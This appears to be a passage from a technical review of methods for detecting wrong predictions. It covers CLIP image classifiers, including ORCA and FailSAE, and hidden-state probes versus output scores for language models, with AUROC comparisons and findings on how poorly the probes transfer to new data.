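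On ImageNet, nearly all of the improvement comes from describing the classes better, and the softmax ranks errors about as well as ORCA. EuroSAT is the only dataset where ORCA's AUROC is more than a point above that of both baselines. ORCA does reduce confident errors on some datasets. On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, ORCA accepts 52.7% of wrong answers, while DescCLIP accepts 58.8%.

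These gains are much smaller than ViLU's, which fits the view that most of ViLU's advantage comes from labelled errors. But ORCA also uses some labels, because for the data sets with many classes, Nguyen and colleagues chose the concepts that best matched the images of each class.

### Naming the type of failure

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, September 2026) combines readable concepts with a trained detector. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active for any one image. Many of these features match something a person can recognize, such as an acoustic guitar or a pool table. FailSAE has 49,152 features and passes the 300 most active ones to a small network that classifies the prediction as correct, an ordinary error, an error caused by image damage, or an error caused by a deliberate attack.

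The autoencoder first learns to reconstruct CLIP's activations, then the small network learns to predict failures from the features, and finally both train together. Without this joint training, AUROC on ImageNet fell from 81.4 to 70.2.

Ma and colleagues tested FailSAE on a mixture of clean, damaged and attacked images. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 93.9 on CIFAR-10, 85.6 on CIFAR-100 and 81.4 on ImageNet. The best competing detector, which takes the raw image as input, reached 91.7, 80.6 and 77.6. FailSAE chose the correct output out of four for 88.0%, 76.3% and 73.0% of the images. Weighting the four groups equally lowers these figures to 66.3%, 68.6% and 67.2%, so FailSAE tended to do worse on the rarer groups.

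A system can use the type of failure to choose how to respond. When FailSAE detects an attack, the system can cover one region of the image after another until the predicted chance of a correct answer exceeds 0.85, then classify the image again. This corrected 81.2% of the errors caused by patch attacks, which paste a misleading pattern onto part of an image.

The baselines don't include CLIP's softmax score, so the results don't show whether FailSAE beats it. FailSAE's AUROCs can't be compared with ViLU's either, because ViLU's tests contained no deliberately damaged or attacked images. Ma and colleagues built the training and test sets in much the same way, with four kinds of damage and two kinds of attack. FailSAE may be recognizing the marks these six procedures leave, and it might not name a new kind of failure correctly.

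### Why a likely sentence may be a wrong answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, applying a softmax over its vocabulary at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that particular wording of the answer, so the product is only superficially similar to the MSP.

Suppose someone asks who wrote *Hamlet*, and the model gives "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.40, "William Shakespeare" 0.35 and "It was Shakespeare" 0.15. The three wordings total 0.90, but the one the model writes, "Shakespeare", has only 0.40. On another question, the model gives "1912" a probability of 0.60 and "1913" 0.40. Ranking the written answers by probability puts "1912" above "Shakespeare", although the model gives Shakespeare a higher total probability across all wordings (0.90) than it gives 1912 (0.60).

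Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.90 and a twenty-token answer 0.36. Even adding up the probabilities of all wordings of an answer may not give the chance that it is true, because the model was first trained to predict how texts continue, and many texts repeat the same mistake.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because the model only has to produce a letter. For open questions, researchers have tried other scores that need no training. To compute semantic entropy, they sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. Self-consistency is how often the sampled answers agree. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied a third score, the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer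 is correct.

The trained alternative is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states (its internal activation vectors) as input. It learns from answers marked right or wrong, like an auxiliary head on an image classifier.

### Probes and output scores on the same questions

The size of a probe's advantage depends heavily on the score it is compared with. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared a probe with three output scores on medical questions. The probe's AUROC was 13 to 31 points higher than token entropy's, which measures how spread out the token probabilities are, and 6 to 11 points higher than self-consistency's. The probe led the model's rating of its own answer by 5 points on Gemma-2-2B and 4 on Gemma-3-4B, but the probe and the self-rating were within a point of each other on the larger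 Qwen2.5-7B and tied on Llama-3-8B.

Li, Ma and Wang (October 2026) ran a harder test in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They trained a baseline on everything visible from outside the model: the question, the answer, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated samples and the model's stated confidence. They then added a probe's score and measured the change on the same questions. In one task, the model had to recall the identifier of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives AUROC in percent.

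| Task | Model | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5-7B | 98.9 | 94.4 | 99.1 | 0.2 |
| Recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 91.5 | 97.5 | 0.4 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.0 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 2.9 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 6.0 |

The gain grows steadily as the baseline gets worse. Hidden states add almost nothing on the recall task, even though their score on their own looks most impressive there, at 94.4. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, Li and colleagues improved the baseline by including the model's full response instead of only the chosen option, which cut the gain from 6.0 to 3.9 points.

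A larger supply of errors seems to matter less for language models than for ViLU. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input to a probe on five models and seven question sets. Probes came close to their best AUROC with 128 to 256 labelled answers. Simple linear probes on hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat, though combining hidden states with output probabilities reliably helped. Even with 1,700 errors, ConfidNet barely improved on the MSP. A few hundred answers contain far fewer errors than that, so the weaker baseline better explains the probes' larger gains.

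### What happens when the questions change

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tests how well more than 2,000 trained probes transfer. Its main measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for random scores and negative for scores worse than random. The table compares the probability of the answer, which needs no training, with a probe called SAPLMA that reads a middle layer. Each figure averages three test sets. The short answers come from question sets such as TriviaQA, and the long ones from medical questions and news summaries.

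| Answers and model | Answer probability | Probe, trained on the same data set | Several other data sets, including the same task | One other data set, same task | Several data sets, different task | One data set, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short, Gemma-2-9B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Long, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
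| Long, Gemma-2-9B | −0.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

For short answers, the probe beat the answer probability on Llama but lost to it on Gemma, even when the training and test questions came from the same data set. When the training questions came from other data sets, the probe lost in every case. Only one trained method beat the answer probability on short answers when tested on a new data set, by 0.59 to 0.57 on Llama, and that method also uses the answer probability. For long answers, the answer probability was useless and the probe clearly helped, but most of that benefit disappeared on new data.

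How researchers mark the answers affects the size of the drop. The table uses AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement with a reference answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, the probe's score on Llama's short answers fell less, from 0.68 on familiar data to between 0.31 and 0.55 across all the kinds of new data.

The hidden states still contain the information when the data change. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked well when they trained and tested a separate one on each data set. But the pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones differs between data sets, so the pattern a probe learns from trivia questions is the wrong one for news summaries.

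Srey and colleagues also found that detectors performed clearly worse on new data, especially when the type of question changed. Detectors using compact inputs, such as the ten highest token probabilities, lost less performance than those using raw hidden states. They then trained probes on short benchmark questions and used them to check individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. On Qwen-3-8B, the best of these probes was competitive with methods that need five sampled answers. On Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, scores that need no training were often as good as the probes or better, and some probes were close to chance on some subjects.

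All the models named in these comparisons have 2 to 12 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the largest commercial models, whose hidden states outside researchers usually cannot read.

### Hard questions or wrong answers?

A probe can reach a high AUROC by recognizing hard questions, because AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions. If a model gets 90% of geography questions right and 40% of chemistry questions, a detector that only identifies the subject can rank many errors as more likely to be wrong than correct answers.

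Knowing that a question is hard helps an operator who gets one answer per question, because the model is more likely to be wrong on hard questions. But a detector that uses only the question can't choose between two answers to it, and what it learned about which questions are hard may not apply to a new subject. The text of a question might also be enough to tell whether it is hard, without the model's hidden states.

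The probe for medical questions has little information beyond the question itself, because it reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does the same for 444 programming tasks and reports that prompt length alone predicts success better than chance.

Hidden states seem to add information beyond the visible text. In the multiple-choice test by Li and colleagues, the probe added about 3 to 4 points to a baseline that already had the question, all its options and the full response. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a similar gain. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a classifier without access to hidden states had an AUROC of 77.8, and the probe had 81.4. Adding the probe's score to the classifier's inputs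 raised its AUROC by 3.7 points.

Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states still carry some signal in this comparison. The study used Ouro, a model that runs its layers repeatedly for each token. In a separate test across questions, a probe read the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 75.8, compared with 64.1 for a classifier that read the same text and 51.5 for the token probabilities. Only 45 of those answers were wrong, so the probe's lead over the text classifier could be anywhere from 3 to 21 points.
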